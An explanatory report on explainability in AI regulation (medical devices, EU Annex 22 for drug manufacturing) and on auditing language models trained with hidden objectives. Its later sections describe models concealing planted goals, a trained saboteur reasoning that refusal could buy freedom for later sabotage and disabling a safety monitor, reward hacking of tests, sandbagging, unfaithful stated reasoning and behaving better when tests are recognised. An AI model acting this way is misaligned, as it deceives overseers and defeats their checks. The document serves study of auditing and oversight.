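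The SHAP chart shows which words in a clinical report most affect the medical information the AI extracts. The MHRA suggests that such methods can help developers check a system and reassure regulators that it relies on real data. Participants were more doubtful. They worried that the statistically important factors might not match clinical reasoning, and pointed out that SHAP and LIME use models that also need explaining. They saw value in comparing several methods, since agreement might indicate reliability. However, agreement is weak evidence because attribution methods can be unstable and can share the same flaw.

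As the MHRA describes it, the chart covers how the first model extracts facts, not how the second chooses a treatment. This makes it narrower than it looks but easier to check. If the word "no" has almost no effect on how the first model reads "no sign of spread to the liver", the model may be recording a cancer as more advanced than it is. An auditor can test this by adding and removing the word in a few hundred reports and counting the errors. Even if the chart looked fine, it would not show that the second model chooses the right treatment.

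| Explanation | What a regulator can learn from it | What the regulator would still have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | The purpose, sources and general design | Whether the software works as described |
| Reasoning display | Facts and guidelines that a doctor can look up | Whether the displayed reasons determined the recommendation |
| SHAP chart | Words that may strongly affect the extraction of facts | Whether the extracted facts and the treatments are right |

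### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Readers may be inclined to trust the reasoning display the most because it looks the most like a doctor's justification. The display can be an exact record of what the software did if a fixed rule selected the treatment. But when a language model made the selection, the displayed steps are also text generated by a language model, and they may leave out whatever drove the choice.

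In one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it even when it was wrong. Their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern, so someone who read only the explanation would have thought the model had made a mistake in its reasoning.

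Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but a regulator would need results for the model in the device, on medical tasks. The experiments also don't show that stated reasoning is usually wrong, because the researchers chose situations where the model might leave out something that influenced its answer.

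A doctor can still use the display to check facts. Suppose the display shows that a patient's kidneys work normally and that a guideline therefore recommends cisplatin, a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys. The doctor can look up the test result and the guideline. If both match the display, the recommendation may be sound even if the model reached it another way.

To find out whether kidney function affected a recommendation, an auditor has to change it in the record and run the software again. For example, the auditor could take 200 records for which OncoFlow recommends cisplatin and cites normal kidney function, then edit every mention of kidney function so that it is dangerously poor. If the recommendation changes in 190 cases, the stated reason was nearly always a real one. If it changes in only 60, the software would still recommend cisplatin for 140 patients with failing kidneys,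 and the drug could harm them. This test requires only black-box access and works on the same principle as swapping the markers on an X-ray. The auditor knew to test kidney function because the display cited it.

### Rules that ask for some explanation

British practice does not strongly require explainability either. The MHRA's record refers to BS/AAMI 34971, a standard for managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices. The standard defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way that people can understand, and calls for the weights of individual features where possible. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, the developer should justify this and take steps to reduce the risk. The FDA's draft also recommends the American version of this standard. Developers can therefore use opaque models but should give reasons for doing so, which is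 close to what Da Silva and Cinà and colleagues suggest.

Workshop participants wanted the MHRA to go somewhat further and set explainability criteria for each group of users. They also wanted developers to test explanations with the people who will rely on them. Some thought patients might need less explanation as the technology matures. The MHRA lists the resulting recommendations in its report on the Airlock pilot and intends them to inform Britain's National AI Commission, which is working on the rules for AI in healthcare. A second phase of the Airlock has since taken on other products, and the work is unfinished. In October 2026, American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

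The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a legal duty to explain. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. The maker must design such a system so that the people using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output. The Act doesn't specify a method of explanation, whereas a draft European rule for medicine factories names feature attribution. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit, that leaves out most medical devices. The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to a year, and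 in 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled on August 2028.

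## A draft European rule that writes feature attribution into test approval

The draft European rule that names feature attribution applies to factories that make medicines. A factory might use a model to check vials for cracks, or to rate how serious a production fault is. The model is not for sale, so it doesn't need clearance to go on the market. The manufacturer tests and approves it, and government inspectors can later ask to see the records. The inspectors use the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which cover topics from clean rooms to paperwork.

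In July 2025, the European Commission asked for comments on a new annex to these guidelines, Annex 22, which covers artificial intelligence. A group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, according to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The six-page text also matters outside Europe. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that foreign manufacturers must meet EU GMP to export to the EU, and that American and British regulators observed the drafting.

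### Which models the draft covers

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models in critical uses, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must be static, so it doesn't keep learning during use, and deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Companies should not use generative AI, including large language models, for critical uses. They may use it elsewhere if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable.

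These limits make explanations more useful as evidence, because a SHAP analysis of a frozen model still describes the model a year later. But explanations can vary even when the model is deterministic. LIME and SHAP usually rely on random samples, so a second run on the same vial can give different scores. A company that wants inspectors to be able to reproduce its explanations has to keep the exact settings, including the random seed.

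### Recording features and reviewing them

Under Section 8 of the draft, a company testing a model for critical use should record which features of the test data contributed to a decision, such as rejecting a vial. Where applicable, it should use feature attribution techniques, such as SHAP or LIME, or visual tools, such as heat maps. Approval of the test results should include a review of these features to make sure that the model relies on "relevant and appropriate features".

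The draft European rule goes further than the FDA's draft guidance on devices, which lets a company leave explanations out. How strongly it requires explainability depends on how one reads the second clause. On a strict reading, a company can't approve a model that relies on inappropriate features, however accurate it is. On a looser reading, the company has to consider the features but may still approve the model. Da Silva's well-tested tool with the strange SHAP result could fail under the strict reading and pass under the looser one.

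The rest of the draft is mostly about testing, and it is much more definite there:

| Subject | What the company should do | How it decides whether the result is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Measure suitable error rates | An expert in the process sets the criteria before the test, at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces |
| Subgroups | Where applicable, divide cases by site, equipment, material or type of defect | The criteria may differ between subgroups |
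| Test data | Keep them out of development, verify the labels and log who has access | The draft describes the safeguards in detail |
| Features | Record them, and review them before approving the results | Not specified |
| Confidence | Log the model's confidence in each output, where applicable | The company sets a threshold and considers marking very uncertain cases "undecided" |
| Performance in use | Monitor error rates and changes in the input data | The company defines the measures |

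A company has to document, investigate and justify any failure to meet a model's accuracy target, but Section 8 sets no such target for explanations. It doesn't specify how many explanations to review, who should review them, or how to check that they are faithful to the model. A company might therefore argue that it had complied by having one engineer look through ten heat maps.

The accuracy target has its own weakness, because a company can't require a model to do at least as well as the old process without knowing how well that process worked. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they want to automate. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry association, adds in its response to the consultation (ISPE (2025)) that AI may change a process so much that nobody can compare the old and new versions directly.

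### A vial inspector with a suspicious heat map

A hypothetical factory fills glass vials with an injectable medicine, and a neural network accepts or rejects each vial from a photograph. The staff who used to do this job caught 90% of cracked vials and wrongly rejected 2% of sound ones, so the company decides before the test that the network must do at least as well. It then tests the network on 400 cracked and 4,000 sound vials that were not used in training. The network catches 380 of the cracked vials (95%) and wrongly rejects 40 of the sound ones (1%). Allowing for chance, its true detection rate is probably at least 92%, so it has met the target.

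The reviewer then looks at the heat maps. For 300 of the 380 cracked vials that the network detected, the brightest area is over a reflection on the shoulder of the glass. The crack is further down and has hardly any colour.

This could happen in at least three ways. The heat map method may highlight any bright shape with sharp edges, as several methods did in the watermark experiment. A crack may change how light travels through the glass, making the altered reflection a real sign of damage. Or, because cracked vials are rare, the company may have collected them over several months and photographed them all at a separate bench where the lamp stood at a different angle. The network could then have learned to recognise the bench.

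The reviewer can start with the heat maps of the accepted vials. If the reflection is just as bright in those, it says little about why the network rejects a vial. To find out whether the network depends on the lamp, the company has to photograph another 100 cracked and 100 sound vials in both positions. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Rejected with the lamp as at the bench | Rejected with the lamp as on the production line |
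|---|---|---|
| 100 cracked vials | 95 | 58 |
| 100 sound vials | 40 | 1 |

The lamp's position strongly affects the network's decisions, and on the production line the network catches only 58% of cracked vials. If the line fills a million vials a week and one in 10,000 is cracked, 100 vials a week are cracked. The staff would have missed 10 of them. The company would have expected the network to miss 5, but the network would miss 42.

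Monitoring might take a long time to reveal this, although the draft specifically mentions watching for lighting changes. The network would wrongly reject about 10,000 sound vials a week, so nobody would notice that the rejects included 37 fewer cracked vials than expected. If staff re-inspected 10,000 accepted vials, they would find 0.4 cracked ones on average. A confidence threshold would not help either if the network was confident that every vial with an ordinary reflection was sound.

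But the company could have found the fault without a heat map. Under the draft, test data should represent the conditions of use, and subgroups may be defined by equipment. A table of results by camera would have had an empty cell, because there were no cracked vials from the production line. Heat maps are a second way to notice the problem, and they are most useful if nobody recorded where each photograph came from.

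### What a reviewer could do about it

Section 8 gives the reviewer good grounds to withhold approval until the company has done the lamp test. The test might take only a day, and no patient has to wait for a treatment or risk a wrong one, so the reviewer doesn't need to accept or reject the network because of a heat map alone. The reviewer also knows where each crack is and can compare it with the highlighted area, which doctors reading a heat map of an X-ray often can't do.

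Moving a real lamp also fits the draft better than editing the photographs. The draft discourages companies from generating test data, for example with generative AI, and expects a full justification if they do. Altered images like those in the skin-lesion audit would need such a justification. If the company retrains the network on photographs from both lamp positions, it will generally need new vials for the next test, because the final test should not include objects already used in training.

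But suppose the network had caught 95 cracked vials in both lamp positions, and the heat maps still highlighted the reflection. Under a strict reading of section 8, the maps would still count against the network, and the draft doesn't settle whether good test results outweigh an odd explanation. Approval seems right, since the lamp test measured what the network does, while the maps may reflect a quirk of the method that produced them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a network that classified defects on silicon wafers with 95% to 96% accuracy. Its Grad-CAM heat maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes. A reviewer who insisted on sensible heat maps would have to reject this network or try another explanation tool.

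A company can fill some of the gaps by writing a rule for explanations into its test plan. For example, an expert could outline the crack in 200 photographs, and the plan could call for a further test if the area highlighted on the heat map missed the crack in more than 10% of them. Using this threshold as a pass mark would be riskier, because a developer could then choose whichever heat map method made the model look best.

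Researchers have already used explanations in similar ways. In *The Automated Inspection of Opaque Liquid Vaccines* (2020), researchers located the regions that mattered to their classifiers to check that the classifiers were learning to find anomalies inside the vials. *Product Inspection Methodology via Deep Learning* (2021) proposes that factory managers collect the images with unreliable heat maps and retrain the network on them. This may help, but the managers would still need to count the network's errors on new images, because better-looking heat maps would not prove that it makes fewer mistakes.

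### An error that appeared only when someone compared sites

In November 2026, Sachin Bhandari, who advises drug companies on compliance, described a real failure in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European company had built an AI tool to classify deviations, which are incidents where production departs from approved procedures. The tool read a description of the incident, asked a few questions, and proposed a risk level and corrective measures. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable.

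During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared the classifications by site. One site's deviations had always been rated medium or low risk, although some should have been high. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, whereas this one did packaging. It gave lower ratings when words from its training data, such as "sterile", were missing.

Nobody could see this in a single case. If, to take a made-up figure, 10% of deviations are normally high risk, any one deviation has a 90% chance of being rated medium or low. But the chance of 60 such ratings in a row is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. A run like this is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault, because packaging may really have fewer serious incidents.

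An explainability tool might easily have missed the problem. LIME only deletes words, so it can't show the effect of a word that was never there. SHAP can attribute part of a rating to a missing word, but only if the developer treats each word as a feature that may be present or absent and compares the report with others that contain the missing word. At the sterile site, either tool might have shown that "sterile" raised the risk rating. A reviewer following section 8 would probably have approved of that, because a threat to sterility is serious.

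The same explanation would have been much more useful when the company first considered using the tool for packaging. Anyone who knew how heavily the tool relied on "sterile" could have predicted trouble at a site where people rarely write the word. A test on the packaging site's own deviations would have shown the problem directly. The draft lists geographical site among the possible subgroups and expects companies to consider retesting a model when the process around it changes. After the review, the client required a formal change and an assessment for any use at a new site.

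The case also raises doubts about relying on human approval. Under the draft, a company that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's training and consistency, and may have to check every output. In Bhandari's example, people approved every output. They could have been perfectly consistent and still missed the pattern, since none of them was comparing sites.

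### The consultation and the unfinished text

The consultation ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025, and EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the annex. Section 8 does not seem to have been the main point of dispute. ISPE reviewed the draft line by line and proposed changes to the clauses on accuracy targets, test data, confidence scores and human review, but did not comment on either clause of section 8. In *LFF’s Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, the Finnish research consortium LifeFactFuture objected to categorical bans on AI and didn't mention section 8 either.

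However, ISPE also wants the annex to state what regulators expect and leave companies to decide how to achieve it, which could remove the references to SHAP, LIME and heat maps from section 8 but keep the review of features. It objects, too, that the draft's definition of a feature, roughly a pattern that can be summed up in simpler and more general terms, is abstract and ambiguous. ISPE would define a feature as a measurable property that the model uses as input. That is clearer for a table of temperatures and pressures, but in a photograph it could mean the brightness of a single pixel, which no reviewer could call appropriate or inappropriate. The draft's vaguer wording at least lets a reviewer treat a crack or a reflection as a feature.

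*Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments*, a review published in June 2025, shortly before the consultation opened, makes the case for such a clause. It describes explainability as crucial for regulatory acceptance because regulators expect manufacturers to understand the logic behind a model's predictions and justify it scientifically. This suggests that inspectors will ask for explanations, but it doesn't show that reviewing them finds faults.

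Drapeau criticises section 8 more directly. Drapeau argues that SHAP and LIME can provide useful information when the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs is simple enough to trace. But a large language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and Drapeau thinks a plausible explanation of this kind can be worse for a regulator than none if it creates unjustified confidence.

The draft avoids this problem by keeping language models out of critical work, but many comments asked EMA to relax that exclusion. In O'Connell's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said the drafters would consider judging a model by its impact on patients and products instead of by whether it is deterministic. EMA held a workshop on this on June 30 and July 1, 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*,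 most of the agency's questions to experts were about models that adapt or give variable outputs, and the guardrails that might make generative AI safe enough. Explainability was not among the six topics in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026).

EMA first expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give a date of early 2027. The annex was still a draft when Bhandari's article appeared on November 4. If the final version allows language models in critical work, regulators will have to decide whether a model's own explanation of a decision counts as a record of the features behind it. If it does, a company could comply with section 8 by filing an explanation generated by the model.

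## Audit exercises on language models trained to have a hidden objective

The draft annex excludes language models from critical work in medicine factories, but people already use them for many other tasks. Ordinary testing works poorly for such general-purpose models. A model that inspects vials has one task, so its maker can test it on photographs of vials taken under the conditions in which it will work. A chat model may have to write a recipe, debug a program and comment on a contract, so no set of test questions can represent its use.

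A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sabotage its developer, Anthropic. In one simulated scenario, an employee pressed the model to release another AI model without authorisation. It refused, but only after writing in its reasoning that this might be a test and that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. A tester who graded only the final action would have counted this as good behaviour.

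Interpretability methods might help because they don't depend on what the model writes. To test this, researchers train a language model to have a hidden objective, much as others planted tags in image models, and ask auditors who don't know the objective to look for it.

### A model that exploited its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It concerned a common stage of training in which a second model, the reward model, scores a chat model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models have flaws, and a chat model that learned to exploit them would give answers that score well instead of answers that serve its users.

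*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers planted this objective in a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

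The auditor had to find the objective behind the model's quirks. A tester who noticed that the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe could have had that quirk corrected, but would have had no reason to check the model's medical advice. Someone who knew that the model was trying to get high scores from a reward model could look up what else reward models supposedly score highly.

Four teams took part, and three found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success had depended crucially on access to the training data. The invented documents were in that data, so a search for "reward model" could find them. The exercise also introduced the technique of having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to conceal the objective when writing as the assistant, but might reveal it when writing as the user.

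A regulator might be able to demand the training data, but a hospital or an outside researcher usually can't. Even with the data, an auditor of an ordinary model may have nothing comparable to search for, because developers don't normally train a model on documents that describe its faults.

### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

While a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each word or part of a word. Single numbers in the list seldom mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that did poorly on artificial data in the laboratory tests, splits each list into a sum of "features":

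activations ≈ a₁ × feature₁ + a₂ × feature₂ + a₃ × feature₃ + …

Nearly all the weights a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are zero at any one point in the text. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where its weight is highest. For example, they call it a tax law feature if those passages are all about tax law. An auditor can then see which labelled features are active while the model answers a question.

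In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor was an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and plan its own investigation. With only ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8. The tool showed active features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government even on generic prompts, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the answers showed a bias against regulation in that one field.

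AI agents also attempted the 2025 exercise. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to finding the objective. In one run, an agent suspected from the model's internal features that it recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to the model.

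However, the two kinds of evidence were less separate than they seem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The tool may have worked partly as a complicated way of searching those documents. An auditor without the training data may also be unable to build a sparse autoencoder that finds the objective.

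### AuditBench

One planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. All the models started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose parameters are public.

The team trained each behaviour into models using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of answers that concealed the behaviour or with both these examples and penalties for confessing. These combinations gave four models for each behaviour.

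An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It finished each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table shows the average success rates for some of the tools that only question the model. In the assisted versions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the agent got all the answers at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
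|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a piece of raw text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, assisted | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words the auditor chose, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |

Tools that read or alter the model's internals did worse than the assisted questioning tools, and whether they helped at all depended on how the team had trained the model:

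| Training that planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success from five tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples only | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Examples and penalties | −3.8 points |

Extra information can make an auditor worse. One tool altered the activations in a way meant to make the model more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agents then chased these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agents had good evidence but didn't understand what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems,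 but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Questioning also did best in the AI regulation example. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and 15 with each of two of the assisted questioning tools. For a model that gave only praise to Anthropic's researchers, no tool that used internals helped. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing users from different companies.

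These results favour questioning, but the best questioning tools require an auditor to choose the first words of the model's reply or run the model on raw text, and a company's public service may not allow either. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might make better use of the internal evidence.

Some audits may have failed because the test models seldom showed the behaviour that auditors were meant to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against a control, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, by showing their documented behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the control did.

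The benchmark also has no control models. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates measure how often an agent found one, not how often it would have reported one in a model that had none. Because an agent is allowed ten guesses, even a successful report could contain nine wrong ones.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. It consists of two language models that learn together:

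1. The first model receives a list of activations, h, and writes a short description of it.
2. The second model sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Call its attempt ĥ.
3. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that make ĥ close to h, and teaches the second to reconstruct more accurately.

They measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction captures:

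share captured = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average list of activations, and the double bars mean the distance between two lists. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The team's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. The formula does not reward a description for being true or even readable, so the team relied on starting both models from ordinary summaries of texts and on a penalty for drifting too far from normal language.

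They then gave the method to agents auditing the 2025 model. These agents could identify the hidden objective without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the method's descriptions at points along the response, and found the behaviour described in one of them as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the objective. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the descriptions did not improve the results.

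The audit succeeded partly because of earlier research on this model. A language model computes activations in many successive layers, and the team chose the layer where previous researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed particular quirks but not the objective. An auditor without this earlier research would not know which layer to read, and might have to train several autoencoders to find out. Training even one is expensive. For Gemma-3-27B, a model of moderate size, the main part of the training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

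The method can also help show whether models recognise when they are being tested. The team read descriptions from 50 random points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response if any description mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, they counted more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They counted only two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

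Nobody can directly check what the model suspected, so the team tested whether the count changed as expected. The count rose when the team altered the activations to suggest a test, and it stayed the same or fell when they rewrote the questions to look like ordinary requests. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something real. The percentages mean little on their own, because a count based on 100 points would have been higher, but they are more useful for choosing between two versions of a test.

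### False descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and a statement that recurred at several points in the text was more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

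An auditor can check statements about the text by reading it, but has no similar way to check statements about the model's reasoning, which matter most in an audit. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false. If the description mentions dogs and the text is a baking recipe, the description is probably wrong, but the model might for some reason have been computing something about dogs.

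*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that descriptions can pass the reconstruction test by conveying only the gist, or by using a private code that the second model has learned to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so codes were probably not a serious problem in their autoencoders. Descriptions that convey only the gist remain a serious problem, since one with the right theme and the wrong details could still score well.

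Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false statements by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Longer training also improved the reconstructions but made the descriptions less useful for some tasks, such as revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem. An auditor therefore needs more from a developer than the reconstruction score.

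Another objection is that such a method may only restate the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this with models trained to hint at a secret word and never say it. Several models receive the same message, so an autoencoder that only restated the message could not identify which word each one was hiding. Bazzani and Mossing also tested the objection, by asking a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. It usually guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays, so the descriptions contained information it could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the essays alone. An auditor who has a stronger model available may do better by having it read the conversation.

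### Faults that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviours that had arisen naturally. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but its results could be higher than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

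They turned many such experiments into a prediction task. A language model read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did this with and without the help of a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, none of the tools helped. The change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all the settings they tried, which is indistinguishable from zero. Two other models also predicted no better with the tools.

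The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. In the example, a description might mention the name "max" and the wrong range without suggesting that one led to the other. The natural language autoencoder stated the link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Planted objectives are probably easier to see than the causes of natural errors because they are unrelated to the conversation. If a model has a secret word, the word may be active before anyone has said anything related to it, so an auditor only has to look for something that doesn't fit the context. The cause of a natural error is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) makes a similar point about training a model on a narrow set of examples, the usual way to plant a behaviour.

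But planting a fault can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks. Some of the models had lost general knowledge or fluency when the quirks were planted. The logit lens, which shows the words that a model's intermediate activations point towards, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. They also planted three medical biases, including one towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women and one towards lower doses for Asian patients. Auditors again did better on the less damaged models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that the results of interpretability methods depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model. A success rate from one set of planted faults may therefore be too high or too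 low for faults that arise naturally.

Karvonen and colleagues' result is limited to behaviours that a change in the prompt can explain. An auditor can investigate those without predicting anything, by editing the prompt and running the model again, as with the markers on X-rays. A full investigation by an AI agent costs about one or two dollars. Interpretability methods would be most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Their failure on easier questions is a reason for caution about these harder ones, though it doesn't show that the methods fail there too.

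### When some of the models are sound

In a real review, the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Treutlein and colleagues came closer to this by mixing three saboteurs with two benign models. An automated agent tested each model in about 2,100 simulated conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to read the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

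The evidence came entirely from what the models wrote and did. In one conversation, a saboteur "repaired" a crashing safety monitor by making it detect nothing. The automated agent's summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the few incriminating conversations were hard to pick out among thousands that were merely odd. The researcher found the incriminating ones by reading the conversations with the most alarming scores. The benign models also did some suspicious things, including a false report by one that was acting as a monitor, and a real audit would have had to investigate these. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result provides little evidence about a model that conceals its aims.

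Concealment made a large difference in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise with ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models. Sparse autoencoders and some other tools looked promising, but only after the exercise, when the auditors already knew which models were underperforming. The sandbagging paper calls this weak evidence that the tools would have worked in a blind audit.

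An audit that finds nothing is the hardest result for a reviewer to interpret. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden objective and the audit never raises a false alarm. In AuditBench, the best questioning tool found 86.6% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents and that had the weaker protection against confession. If real objectives were that easy to find, a clean audit would lower the chance of one from 5% to 0.7%. For behaviours learned from conversations, with the stronger protection, the average success rate was 22.2%, and a clean audit would lower the chance only to 3.9%. The reviewer can't tell which figure applies without knowing how an objective would have got into the model and how well the model would hide it.

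## Interpretability in a developer's own review before releasing a model

Large AI developers publish a system card with each major model, which describes the tests they ran before release and the results. Anthropic's cards are the best public record of how a company uses evidence from a model's internals before selling it. Anthropic runs most of the tests itself and makes the release decision.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

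The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an early example. In about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. It also behaved very well in the audit, so Anthropic needed to know whether this was because it had recognised the test.

The researchers first used sparse autoencoders to see which features inside the model had become more active during the later stages of training, measured on transcripts relevant to misbehaviour. Features for tests and for fake or suspicious content were among those that had grown most. This showed that the model had come to represent such things more strongly, but not that its behaviour depended on those representations.

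They then altered the activations, a technique called steering. In its simplest form, the researcher runs the model on texts that look like tests and texts that look like real use, and takes the difference between the average activations:

v = (average h for tests) − (average h for real use)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. While the model works through a new scenario, the researcher subtracts some of this difference at every step:

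h′ = h − αv

α sets the strength of the edit. If the model misbehaves more often with h′ than with h, its recognition of tests was probably suppressing the misbehaviour. The logic is the same as in the marker swaps on X-rays, except that the researcher edits the model's internal numbers instead of its input.

When Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its recognition of tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios, but generally no more than earlier Claude models had without steering. So some of its good behaviour depended on recognising tests, but Anthropic could still argue that the model was an improvement. The steering may have removed only part of the recognition. A large enough change to the activations can also damage a model in other ways, so a researcher has to compare the result with the effects of random changes of the same size.

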